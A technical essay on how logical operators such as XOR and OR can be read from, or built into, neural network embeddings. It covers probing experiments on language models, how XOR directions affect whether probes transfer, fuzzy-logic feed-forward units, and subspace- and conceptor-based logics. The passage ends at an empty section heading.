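The proof that no straight line can compute XOR applies only to the plane formed by the two scores. An embedding has thousands of other coordinates, some of which might encode XOR. Rohin Shah, a co-author of a Google DeepMind paper on probes, suggested that, at least in that paper's setting, language models that linearly represent two features often represent their XOR as well. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Sam Marks set out to refute this idea but ended up supporting it.

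Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations. Half of the statements, with their negations, got the prefix "Alice:" and the rest got "Bob:". Each input then had three features:

- has_alice: the input starts with "Alice:".
- has_not: the statement contains the word "not".
- label: the statement is true.

"Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." has all three features. Marks ran the inputs through LLaMA-2-13B and took the layer-14 embedding of the final full stop, a vector of 5,120 numbers. He then trained logistic regression probes on 80 per cent of the data. The probes for XORs of these features were perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining 20 per cent.

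The right baseline for these XOR scores is 75 per cent rather than 50. OR and XOR differ only when both features are present, so if the four combinations are equally common, a probe for OR gets 75 per cent on XOR even if the network doesn't represent XOR. A probe needs more than the two features alone to reach near-perfect accuracy.

The XOR of has_not and label is true exactly when the claim would be true without the "not", and a model could well need that to judge the whole sentence. But Marks could also read has_alice XOR has_not, which has no obvious use. Marks then subtracted the average embedding of the negated statements from the embedding of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without "not". After this step no linear probe can read has_not, but probes still read its XORs with the other two features. The result also held when the names came at the end, and when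 the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect has_alice and has_not, since a given word still produces a consistent signal. They couldn't detect label, and their accuracy on has_alice XOR has_not was at most 75 per cent.

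The data split had a flaw that pushed accuracy well below 50 per cent on some features. A statement and its negation share a city but have opposite labels, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that memorises cities gets the test statement wrong. Because the flaw lowers accuracy, it can't explain the near-perfect XOR probes, but it could have hidden a weak XOR in the shuffled network.

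Other attempts had mixed results. A commenter on the post tried the "Alice" and "Bob" prefixes on 100,000 Amazon reviews with a different, internal model. Probes reached over 90 per cent accuracy on the name and on the review's sentiment, but at most 75 per cent on their XOR, about what a probe for OR would score on XOR. The commenter expressed low confidence in this result. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, XOR accuracy passed 75 per cent only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. XORs of unrelated features are thus easy to read in at least one model, but these reports don't support the claim that every language model represents the XOR of every pair of features.

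### Why XORs might be readable

If the vectors for A and B simply add, the embeddings of "neither", "A only", "B only" and "both" form a parallelogram. For any linear score, the scores of "neither" and "both" then have the same sum as those of "A only" and "B only". XOR requires these sums to be 0 and 2, so no linear score can compute it. But if "both" lies slightly outside the plane of the other three, a linear probe can compute XOR. For example, if the four embeddings are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.2), the probe (1, 1, −10) gives them the XOR values 0, 1, 1 and 0. However, the weight of −10 magnifies any noise in the third coordinate tenfold.

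It is unclear what pushes "both" out of the plane by more than the noise. It may be chance, since a deep network applies so many nonlinear steps that some direction could happen to separate XOR. But the shuffled network had the same depth and no XOR, which is evidence against this explanation. A commenter who passed artificial features through ten random layers found an XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Real language models do repeat information, though perhaps not to that extent.

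Marks leaned towards another explanation, in which the network computes useful features that happen to correlate with "A and B". For instance, it is useful for a network to represent "Michael Jordan" separately from "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan". Since XOR = a + b − 2(a AND b), a probe that can read a and b needs only their AND to compute XOR, and it could approximate that AND by combining many weakly correlated features. Networks could compute many ANDs, as *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that computes more pairwise ANDs than it has neurons. Marks still found it surprising that combining weak correlations would give near-perfect accuracy for features as arbitrary as has_alice and has_not.

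A third proposal, from a commenter, is interference. If the same attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, carry both A and B, the two must share a limited amount of attention. The vector for A then differs slightly depending on whether B is present, and that difference moves the point for "both" out of the plane. If this is right, the XOR direction should be weak, which fits Marks's data. There, has_not lay along the direction of greatest variance and has_alice along the third-greatest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. But XOR would also be weak if it were a by-product of other features, so its weakness alone doesn't show that interference is the cause.

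It is also possible that early layers compute many combinations in advance because later layers might use them. This is plausible for XORs with "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning, but much less plausible for "true" XOR "banana".

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a network from which XOR can be read, but only with large weights. The small network learned to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs switched on at a time. Each neuron in the trained network gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four types, according to which weight each input gets. Reading one input alone takes weights of at most 4 on the four types' outputs, whereas reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it should favour single inputs over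 their XOR, though Newgas notes that some combinations of penalty and network can reverse this.

### What XORs mean for trusting a probe

XORs matter even when an analyst only wants to detect A. Suppose the analyst trains a probe for A on data where B is always absent. A and A XOR B then have identical labels, so training can't separate them and the probe will generally use both. Where B is present, the two labels are opposite, so using A XOR B pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

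The damage this does depends on the relative strength of the XOR. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 when A holds, and a perpendicular coordinate is r when A XOR B holds. With B absent, the difference in means is (1, r), which gives the following scores.

| | A false | A true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B absent, as in training | 0 | 1 + r² | 1 + r² |
| B present | r² | 1 | 1 − r² |

Where B is present, the gap vanishes and the probe is useless if the XOR is as strong as A. If the XOR is half as strong, the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75, and the original threshold still works. If the XOR is stronger than A, the probe gives reversed answers.

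In Marks's data, a truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, so the XOR of name and truth must have been fairly weak. Another truth probe, trained only on statements without "not", transferred less well to negated ones.

No rerun of the "Alice" test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but later studies have examined negation closely. The nearest to a replication is *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), which used the same kind of city statements with the smaller Llama-2-7B. It searched for directions along which the four versions of a statement (with or without "not", with the right or wrong country) differ most. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third by whether "not" was present. Each of these features is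 the XOR of the other two, up to a reversal of yes and no, so this model too has a readable XOR. The method guarantees that the directions are perpendicular, so only the clean separation counts as evidence. The study also tested only an XOR that is useful for the model to compute, not XORs of arbitrary pairs of features.

A truth direction can also give reversed answers. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted one to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so a false negated statement outscored a true one about 92% of the time. A direction estimated from both kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

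*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that the layer also matters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements classified affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, these probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and began to work only in the middle layers.

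Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lies along one that stays stable. The reversing direction held about 38 per cent at layer 7 and the stable one about 10 per cent. Each held about 33 per cent at layer 12, and the stable direction dominated in later layers. In terms of the calculation above, r falls from above 1 to below 1 across the layers. Poulis and colleagues interpret the results as showing that early layers have not yet computed truth. This is compatible with the calculation, because the truth of a negated sentence is an XOR that the network has to compute from whether the original claim is true and whether "not" is present.

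The practical remedy is to vary B in the training data. If B is present in half of the examples, independently of A, then A XOR B is equally common with and without A and drops out of the difference in means. So does every longer XOR that includes B, so the analyst has to balance the individual features but not their combinations. But a feature nobody has thought of may be constant throughout the training set. Analysts already had to watch for features that correlate with the concept, such as "mentions China" in a set where most Chinese cities appear in true statements. Because of XORs, they also have to watch for features that never vary in training and so can't correlate with anything there.

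### A language model with fuzzy operators built in

Instead of searching a trained network for logical operators, one can build them in. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, did so in a language model with 125 million parameters. The feed-forward layers of a language model process each token's embedding separately, and their units normally apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum. Oskin gave a quarter of each layer's budget to units that first compute two degrees of truth,

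A = σ(w_A·x) and B = σ(w_B·x),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The units then output A·B, which is the fuzzy AND, and A·(1 − B), which is "A and not B". There is no separate unit for OR. The layer can still form one, because reversing both weight vectors turns A·B into (1 − A)(1 − B), and by De Morgan's laws this is NOT (A OR B), with OR as the probabilistic sum.

The model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model of the same size. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.36 after two passes through the data, compared with 18.32 for the ordinary model. It was worse at grammar, choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair 79.0 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent for the ordinary model.

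Most of the new units didn't learn to compute logical operations. Beyond the first layer, B usually stayed close to 0.5 whatever the input, which reduces both outputs to half of A. Oskin found fewer than ten units in the whole model that clearly combined two conditions. One could be read as "frequent token and not a content word". But the first layer's logical block was very important, since removing it raised perplexity by about 187.

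How much the networks used logic depended on the task. During language training, the average value of A·B in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087. Oskin also trained small networks of such units on parity, a many-way XOR in which the network must determine whether an odd number of inputs are 1. The share of units that combined two conditions jumped from under 1 per cent to about 48 per cent when the network learned this task. With a single layer, these networks handled parity for 8 inputs, compared with 6 for networks of ordinary units.

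A feed-forward layer sees one token at a time, so none of these units can express "this word or an earlier one was a comparative". Oskin therefore added units that carry a value from token to token:

Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γEₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the degree to which the current token has some property, and γ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the formula takes the maximum over all tokens so far, which acts as an OR that stays true once any token makes it true. Training started with γ = 0.99, but γ fell well below 1 in every unit. After training, the median unit's value halves in about 1.5 tokens.

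Several of these units turned out to be detectors of grammatical cues, which respond to a word that makes a particular function word likely soon afterwards:

| The detector responds to | It makes more likely |
|---|---|
| "more", "rather" | "than" |
| "made", "caused" | "by" |
| "turning", "put" | "into" |
| "neither", "either" | "nor", "or" |

The comparison detector averages 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less" but only 0.05 on "than". In the examples Oskin inspected by hand, the cue came one or two tokens before the predicted word, which matches the short memory. In the best version, the added units also raised the grammar score to 81.0 per cent, about level with the ordinary model after one pass through the data but behind it after two.

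The four detectors compute an OR over positions in the text, meaning that a property holds at the current position or held shortly before. None of them joins two different named concepts, and the detector for "either" only predicts the word "or". By Oskin's rough measure, about 2 per cent of the model's parameters have a function that people can name. Each language model result comes from a single training run, and training broke down in attempts to build more than half of the feed-forward layers from logical units.

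## OR as the span of two subspaces

Quantum logic represents each concept as a subspace of the embedding space. Its OR takes two subspaces and returns another subspace, which further operations can use. A rule such as max(a, b) instead combines two numbers, which probes have to compute from the embedding first, one for each concept.

Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann published this logic in 1936 to describe measurements in quantum physics, but it requires only linear algebra. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, note that Hermann Grassmann discussed its three operations in the 1860s, and they ask whether "vector logic" would be a better name than "quantum logic". In their comparison, a concept in Boolean logic can be any set of points, while a concept in quantum logic has to be a line, a plane or a larger flat space through the origin.

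### The operators and their projectors

If A and B are subspaces, A AND B is their intersection. A OR B is their span, which contains every sum of a vector from A and a vector from B. The span is the smallest subspace that contains both, so it is the join of A and B when we order subspaces by inclusion. OR is not defined as the union because the union of two subspaces may not be a subspace. For example, the union of two different lines through the origin is a cross. NOT A is the orthogonal complement of A, which contains every vector perpendicular to all of A.

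Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, illustrate the operators with three perpendicular directions. The first stands for a man fishing on a boat, the second for a man on a boat who isn't fishing, and the third for a man fishing somewhere else. The first two directions span the plane "man on a boat", whose complement is the third direction. The first and third directions span the plane "man fishing", which is what OR should give for "fishing on a boat or fishing elsewhere". The two planes intersect in the first direction, a man fishing on a boat.

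To compute with subspaces, we use their projectors. If the columns of a matrix X are independent directions that span A, the projector onto A is P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. With Q as the projector onto B and I as the identity matrix, the operators are:

| Operator | If PQ = QP | In general |
|---|---|---|
| NOT A | I − P | I − P |
| A AND B | PQ | the limit of (PQ)ᵏ as k grows |
| A OR B | P + Q − PQ | I minus the limit of ((I − P)(I − Q))ᵏ |

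The formulas for OR follow from those for AND and NOT by De Morgan's laws. The simple versions require the projectors to commute, meaning that PQ = QP. They commute exactly when both subspaces can be spanned by directions from a single set of perpendicular directions. The two planes in the boat example meet this condition. If all the subspaces in a problem share one such set, combining them amounts to combining sets of directions, and every Boolean law holds.

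The x-axis and the diagonal line through (1, 1) don't meet the condition. Their projectors are

P = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Q = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5].

PQ is [0.5, 0.5; 0, 0], while QP is [0.5, 0; 0.5, 0]. Each further multiplication by PQ halves the matrix, so the powers of PQ converge to zero, which is correct because the lines meet only at the origin. But P + Q − PQ gives [1, 0; 0.5, 0.5], whereas the correct result is the identity matrix, since the two lines span the plane.

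Directions estimated from a real network rarely meet at exactly 0 or 90 degrees, so an analyst will usually need the general formulas, which are sensitive to small errors. If two noisy estimates of "animal" give lines one degree apart, "animal AND animal" (their intersection) contains only the origin, and "animal OR animal" (their span) is a whole plane. If the two lines were identical, both operations would return the original line, as the law of idempotence requires.

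Another weakness of NOT is that it relies on right angles, which depend on the choice of inner product, and a language model's training doesn't determine that choice. The span and the intersection are the same for any inner product.

### Three lines that break the distributive law

Subspaces satisfy commutativity, idempotence and De Morgan's laws, but not distributivity. Let X be the x-axis, Y the y-axis and D the diagonal. X OR Y is the whole plane, so

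D AND (X OR Y) = D.

But D meets each axis only at the origin, so

(D AND X) OR (D AND Y) = the origin.

The distributive law requires the two results to be equal.

The same three lines show that no assignment of truth values to subspaces can respect both AND and OR. Suppose the whole plane is true and the origin is false. Any two of the lines span the plane, so at least one must be true. They also intersect only at the origin, so they can't both be true. Each pair must therefore contain one true line and one false line, which is impossible because two of the three lines must share a truth value.

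Whether AND or OR is exact depends on what it means for an embedding to have a concept. If the embedding must lie inside the concept's subspace, AND is exact, because a point lies in the intersection exactly when it lies in both subspaces. OR fails, since (1, 1) lies in the span of the two axes but on neither axis. If the embedding only needs a nonzero component in the subspace, OR is exact, because a vector is perpendicular to the span of A and B exactly when it is perpendicular to both. AND then fails, since (1, 1) has a component along each axis but the axes intersect only at the origin. This second definition is also useless with noise, which gives nearly every embedding a small component in every direction.

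Formulas that are equivalent in Boolean logic can also give different subspaces. "If A then B" is usually written as NOT A OR B, which in Boolean logic is the same as NOT A OR (A AND B). If A is the x-axis and B the diagonal, the first formula gives the whole plane, so even a vector on the x-axis, which is in A and not in B, would satisfy "if A then B". The second formula gives only the y-axis. Widdows and colleagues describe how Keith van Rijsbergen chose the second for a theory of search in which a document is relevant if it implies the query.

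### Mixtures that belong to neither concept

Distributivity fails because a span also contains mixtures of vectors from its two subspaces. Widdows and colleagues show when these mixtures are desirable by comparing "70 or 80 miles", said of the distance from Oxford to Birmingham, with "9am or 11am", said of the bus times. The distance is about 74 miles, which fits the first phrase, but nobody would expect a bus at 10am. The span suits the distance, where the two values mark a range, but not the timetable, where they are separate options.

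Most ORs over named categories are like the timetable example. Language models arrange the weekdays in a circle, and the directions from its centre to any two days span the circle's plane. "Monday OR Thursday" therefore includes all seven days. In the two-dimensional picture of animals and flying things, "animal" and "flies" span the entire plane, so "animal OR flies" includes the brick. Every subspace also contains the origin, so an input there belongs to every concept.

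In practice, one measures how far an embedding lies inside a subspace by the length of its projection. For a single direction and an embedding of length 1, this is the absolute value of the cosine similarity. An embedding of length 1 on the diagonal between two perpendicular concept directions, A and B, scores 0.71 on each and 1 on their span, while the max rule would give 0.71. The squares of these lengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For perpendicular concepts, the squares add up like the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, and in quantum mechanics they are interpreted as the probabilities of observing each outcome. Read this way, the diagonal embedding is certainly A or B and equally likely to be either, which is a sensible statement about probabilities, but the embedding may belong to an input that is neither.

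The length of a projection can still be a workable OR score over many concepts. In the earlier case, 25 concept scores each had a noise level of 0.1. If the concepts have perpendicular directions, noise alone gives a projection about 0.5 long on an input with none of the concepts, so a threshold of 0.5 would produce a false alarm on 46 per cent of such inputs. A threshold of 0.75 reduces false alarms to about 0.03 per cent and misses very few inputs that have one concept. The length works far better than the sum of the scores because squaring the scores to compute it favours one large score over many small ones. However, many moderate scores can still exceed the threshold together, and the analyst has to raise the threshold as the number of concepts grows.

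These operators are also hard to match to the subspaces that analysts find. Quantum logic uses only subspaces that pass through the origin, but in the comparison by Appapogu and colleagues, the subspaces that best captured a concept were shifted away from it. Subtracting one common average from all embeddings won't bring every concept's subspace to the origin.

### Orthogonal negation in search

The first practical success of these operators was with NOT. A user interested in spiders might search for "web NOT internet". A Boolean search engine handles this by discarding the documents that contain the word "internet", which leaves those about browsers and servers that happen not to use it. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, changed the query vector instead. If a is the wanted term and b the unwanted one, the new query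 is

a NOT b = a − ((a·b)/(b·b)) b,

which is the projection of a onto the orthogonal complement of b.

For example, suppose the vector for "suit" is (1, 1), the sum of a lawsuit sense (1, 0) and a garment sense (0, 1). Then "suit NOT lawsuit" is (0, 1). A document about attorneys with vector (0.9, 0.1) scores 1 on the original query and 0.1 on the new one, even if it doesn't contain the word "lawsuit". A document about tailoring with vector (0.1, 0.9) falls only from 1 to 0.9. If the two senses weren't perpendicular, the projection would also remove part of the garment sense.

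Widdows found that orthogonal negation reduced the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted terms by up to 76 per cent compared with Boolean methods, but this doesn't show whether users received more useful documents. A later experiment by Basile, Caputo and Semeraro (2011), which Widdows and colleagues summarize, measured usefulness directly. The researchers averaged the vectors of five relevant documents, made the average orthogonal to one irrelevant document, and ranked the results again. Mean average precision, which is high when relevant documents come first, rose by up to 10.8 per cent relative to a standard baseline. With 40 relevant and 40 irrelevant documents, it rose by 66 per cent. Some of that larger gain presumably came from the 80 relevance judgments and would have appeared with another way of combining them.

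Excluding several terms from a query involves OR because, by De Morgan's laws, "NOT b AND NOT c" is NOT (b OR c). The query should therefore be perpendicular to the span of b and c. Removing the terms one at a time isn't enough, because removing c can bring back a component along b. For example, if the query is (1, 1, 1), b is (1, 0, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing b gives (0, 1, 1), and then removing c gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which is no longer perpendicular to b. Removing the span of both gives (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to each. Mixtures of b and c cause less trouble here, since a document that mixes two unwanted topics is usually unwanted too.

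A positive OR query is harder to use because the query is a subspace, while the documents are vectors. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) mentions the difficulty of evaluating the similarity between a vector and a subspace among the practical problems Widdows discussed. Basile and colleagues avoided this difficulty by averaging the relevant documents into a single vector.

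### Conceptors: subspaces with degrees

A subspace either contains a direction or doesn't, but real data vary a lot along some directions and a little along many others. The conceptors in Herbert Jaeger's *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* instead give each direction a degree of membership between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network passes through states x while it processes a pattern. The conceptor of the pattern is the matrix C that minimises

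the average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term rewards a matrix that leaves the states unchanged, and the second rewards small entries. The number α, called the aperture, sets the balance. Let R be the correlation matrix of the states, which is the average of xxᵀ. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives (I − C)R = α⁻²C, and solving for C gives

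C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C scales a state's component along each main axis of the data by σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the mean square of the states along that axis. With α = 1, the factor is 0.8 for an axis with mean square 4 and 0.2 for an axis with mean square 0.25. As α grows, every factor above zero approaches 1, and C approaches the projector onto the span of the data. Conceptors can also steer a network, because multiplying its state by C at every step keeps the state within the pattern's region.

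The OR comes from imagining a network that alternates at random between two patterns, spending half the time on each. All one can say of its current pattern is that it is the first or the second. If the patterns have correlation matrices R and Q, the combined data have (R + Q)/2. Jaeger drops the division by 2 and, with α = 1, defines

C OR B = (R + Q)(R + Q + I)⁻¹.

For NOT, Jaeger inverts the correlation matrix, so that directions with much variation become directions with little. The AND follows from De Morgan's laws. When C and B have only values strictly between 0 and 1, the operators need just the two conceptors and not the original data:

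- NOT C = I − C
- C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- C OR B = (I + (C(I − C)⁻¹ + B(I − B)⁻¹)⁻¹)⁻¹

Along an axis that the two conceptors share, the term C(I − C)⁻¹ in the formula for OR is c/(1 − c), the odds that correspond to c, and OR adds the odds of the two conceptors. For c = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the odds are 4 and 1, which add up to 5, and odds of 5 correspond to 5/6, or about 0.83.

If all the values are 0 or 1, the conceptors are projectors and their operators are those of quantum logic. For conceptors in general, the operators satisfy commutativity, associativity, double negation and De Morgan's laws. Distributivity fails because it already fails for projectors. Idempotence also fails. C OR C equals C with its aperture multiplied by √2, because merging a dataset with itself without dividing by 2 doubles the correlation matrix. Keeping the division would make OR idempotent, but then "C or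 nothing" would be weaker than C, and the OR of three patterns would depend on which two we merged first.

Conceptors handle near-duplicates better than subspaces do. If two elongated clouds of points in a plane are tilted one degree apart, the lines that represent them as subspaces intersect only at the origin. If each cloud has mean square 4 along its length and 0.01 across it, the AND of their conceptors has a value of 0.66 along the shared direction, compared with 0.67 without the tilt.

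Conceptors still can't exclude mixtures, because they are computed from a correlation matrix, which records how widely points spread but not how they are arranged. Suppose pattern A has states at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and pattern B has states at (0, 2) and (0, −2). The conceptor for A OR B has the value 0.8 in every direction of the plane. A third pattern with states at the four corners (±2, ±2) has exactly the same conceptor, although none of its states lies on either axis. Merging the two datasets represents OR faithfully, but summarising the merged data by its spread discards the information needed to distinguish states that belong to A or B from mixtures of the two.

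Jaeger tested the operators on the task of identifying which of nine men had pronounced a pair of Japanese vowels. A random network of ten neurons processed the recordings, and each speaker j received a conceptor Cⱼ. Jaeger also computed a second conceptor for each speaker, Nⱼ = NOT (the OR of the other eight), which represents "nobody else". A recording's score for speaker j was xᵀCⱼx + xᵀNⱼx, where x holds the network's response. Over 50 random networks, this method averaged 3.4 errors on 370 test recordings, compared with 8.4 using only Cⱼ and 5.9 using only Nⱼ. The OR of eight speakers therefore carried useful information, but correct classification only required the right speaker to score highest, which can happen even if the ORs are not exactly right.

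### Subspaces that a network learns

Instead of calculating subspaces from recorded data, Moreira and colleagues train a network to produce them. A subspace has a whole number of dimensions, which gradual training can't adjust. Earlier "quantum embeddings" dealt with this through multi-step optimisation that forced each matrix to be a projector. Moreira and colleagues use a soft projector:

P̃ = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

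The columns of X are now vectors that the network learns, and λ is a small positive number. The soft projector P̃ scales each principal direction of X by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the corresponding singular value. These factors, which are eigenvalues of P̃, lie between 0 and 1 and vary smoothly with σ, so training can add or remove a dimension gradually. P̃ is a conceptor, with XXᵀ in place of R and λ in place of α⁻², but Moreira and colleagues define AND and OR differently. They use the formulas for commuting projectors, so AND is P̃Q̃ and OR is P̃ + Q̃ − P̃Q̃.

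To test whether concept i falls under concept j, they use an inclusion score:

inclusion of i in j = Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a projector equals the number of dimensions in its subspace. If "dog" is a line inside a plane for "animal", the inclusion of "dog" in "animal" is 1 and the inclusion of "animal" in "dog" is 1/2. Cosine similarity can't express this difference because it is the same in both directions. For exact projectors, inclusion is 1 only when the first subspace lies entirely inside the second. A soft projector's inclusion is below 1 even in itself. For example, if its nonzero eigenvalues are all 0.8, its inclusion in itself is 0.8.

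The first experiments used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from specific to general. Each of its 82,115 noun entries had its own matrix X. For every true pair, such as "dog" and "animal", training increased the overlap Tr(P̃ᵢP̃ⱼ) relative to the overlap with 19 random unrelated entries. The updates expand a subspace into directions that only its partner has, and they stop once one subspace contains the other.

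Moreira and colleagues ranked all pairs by overlap and got a mean average precision of 98.6 per cent for the true noun pairs. Ordinary 128-dimensional vectors got 95.1 per cent, and the better of two hyperbolic embeddings, which use a curved space suited to trees, got 92.8. The test used the same pairs as the training, so it measures how well the space can store a hierarchy. Subspaces also had a large advantage in size, since each X has 128 × 128 entries and an ordinary vector has 128, though Moreira and colleagues could compress the results up to fourfold with little loss.

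A test on withheld links is more informative. Training included all the direct links, such as "dog" to its immediate category, and a share of the indirect ones that follow from them. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for subspaces in 128 dimensions and for the strongest rival, a ten-dimensional embedding based on half-spaces:

| Share of indirect links in training | Subspaces | Strongest rival |
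|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.4 | 52.2 |
| 10% | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| 25% | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| 50% | 95.5 | 97.0 |

Subspaces had a clear advantage when indirect links were scarce but not absent. On 2,163 noun pairs, the learned spaces also had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's judgments of the degree to which one noun is a type of another. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.59.

General words acquired more dimensions than specific ones, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between a noun's position in the hierarchy and the trace of its matrix. The OR of quantum logic would lead us to expect this, because if "animal" contains both "dog" and "sparrow", it must contain their span, which has more dimensions than either. But the training only requires "animal" to contain the span. It doesn't require the span of all the animals to equal "animal" or to exclude unrelated concepts.

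### Composed sentences, without OR

For sentences, Moreira and colleagues added a component that turns a standard encoder's output into a soft projector. They trained it on SNLI, which contains about 550,000 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, each labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). If the premise entails the hypothesis, the premise's subspace should lie inside the hypothesis's. After training, the scores were close to 1 for entailed hypotheses, close to 0 for contradicted ones and around 0.5 for neutral ones. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the best subspace model correctly judged whether the premise entails the hypothesis in 91.9 per cent of cases, compared with 91.7 per cent for the best vector model.

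The difference appeared when they combined hypotheses that the models had only seen separately. They took 150 premises, each with two entailed hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and one contradicted hypothesis, h₃. One premise describes two children who sit on a red picnic blanket and eat sandwiches. Here h₁ is "People are eating", h₂ is "People sitting on a blanket" and h₃ is "People sitting directly on the grass". Each premise yields four composites, for a total of 600:

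| Composite | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| h₁ AND h₂ | entailed |
| h₁ AND NOT h₃ | entailed |
| h₁ AND h₃ | contradicted |
| h₁ AND NOT h₂ | contradicted |

The subspace models combined the hypotheses with P̃Q̃ and I − P̃. The vector models averaged two embeddings for AND and subtracted one from the other for AND NOT. Moreira and colleagues also tested boxes, which can overlap to form an AND but whose complements aren't boxes. The results, as AUROC in per cent, were:

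| Model | AND | AND NOT |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 83–91 | 49–69 |
| Boxes | 90–92 | not available |
| Subspaces | 95–97 | 90–96 |

A score of 50 is chance, so the vector models almost completely failed at negation. Part of that failure may come from using subtraction. A difference of two sentence embeddings doesn't resemble the embeddings the classifier was trained on, and the comparison didn't include Widdows's orthogonal negation, which also works on vectors. Nor did it include classifying each hypothesis separately and looking up the answer in a truth table. That method would have made few errors or none, because Moreira and colleagues had removed the examples whose separate hypotheses a baseline misclassified. They did this to isolate mistakes in combining the hypotheses. On that question the result is strong, because the inclusion score could still be used to classify the subspace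 operators' outputs correctly without any training on composites.

None of the 600 composites in the test contains an OR. The soft OR follows from AND and NOT by De Morgan's laws, since I − (I − P̃)(I − Q̃) equals P̃ + Q̃ − P̃Q̃, so the success of those two operators is some evidence for it. But this construction uses three negations, and no composite in the test had more than one.

The test also couldn't show whether OR wrongly includes premises that entail neither hypothesis. Suppose a premise is neutral towards two hypotheses and has an inclusion score of 0.5 in each. For exact, commuting projectors, its inclusion score in their OR can be anything from 0.5 to 1. A score of 1 is correct if the hypotheses are "the man is tall" and "the man is not tall", but wrong if they are "the man is tall" and "the man is a teacher", because he may be neither. A proper test would need many premises that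 entail neither hypothesis nor their OR.

### What the soft OR does to repeated concepts

The soft OR also fails idempotence. If a concept has an eigenvalue of 0.8 in some direction, combining the concept with itself gives

0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96.

This is the probabilistic sum, applied to directions instead of concept scores. Its AND has the opposite fault: if A scores 0.8, "A AND A" scores only 0.64. "A AND NOT A" should score 0 but scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

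For two copies of a strong direction the error is small. It becomes serious when many concepts share a weak one, such as a trace of sentence length or topic that has nothing to do with any of them:

| Rule | 0.8 OR 0.8 | OR of 25 concepts with 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Conceptor | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Soft projector | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With 25 concepts, the soft projector includes the irrelevant direction almost fully in the OR. A conceptor also includes it, but somewhat less.

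Moreira and colleagues suggest gradually lowering λ to zero where a task needs strict logic. All eigenvalues then become 0 or 1, and the OR of a concept with itself is that concept. But the formula P̃ + Q̃ − P̃Q̃ would still give the span only when the two projectors commute. Training favours this for some pairs, because projectors commute when one subspace contains the other or the two are perpendicular. Two hypotheses that partly overlap, such as "people are eating" and "people are outdoors", may meet neither condition. When their projectors don't commute, the order also matters, since "A OR B" subtracts P̃Q̃ and "B OR A" subtracts Q̃P̃.

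## OR as a region or as a more general concept

Subspaces are flat and pass through the origin, so the span of two concepts can include points that have neither. Regions, meaning sets of points with a boundary, are less restricted. If "animal" and "flies" are regions, OR is their union, which contains exactly the points that lie in at least one of them. One direction and one threshold describe a half-space, but they usually can't describe the union of two half-spaces. Half-spaces are therefore not closed under OR, since a family of shapes is closed under an operator only if the result always belongs to the family, so that further operators can use it.

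The other option is to use the join instead of the union. The join is the narrowest concept that includes both original concepts. For "dog" and "wolf", this might be "canine". A join is easier to represent because it is a single concept, but "canine" also includes foxes, which are neither dogs nor wolves.

### Which operators each shape keeps

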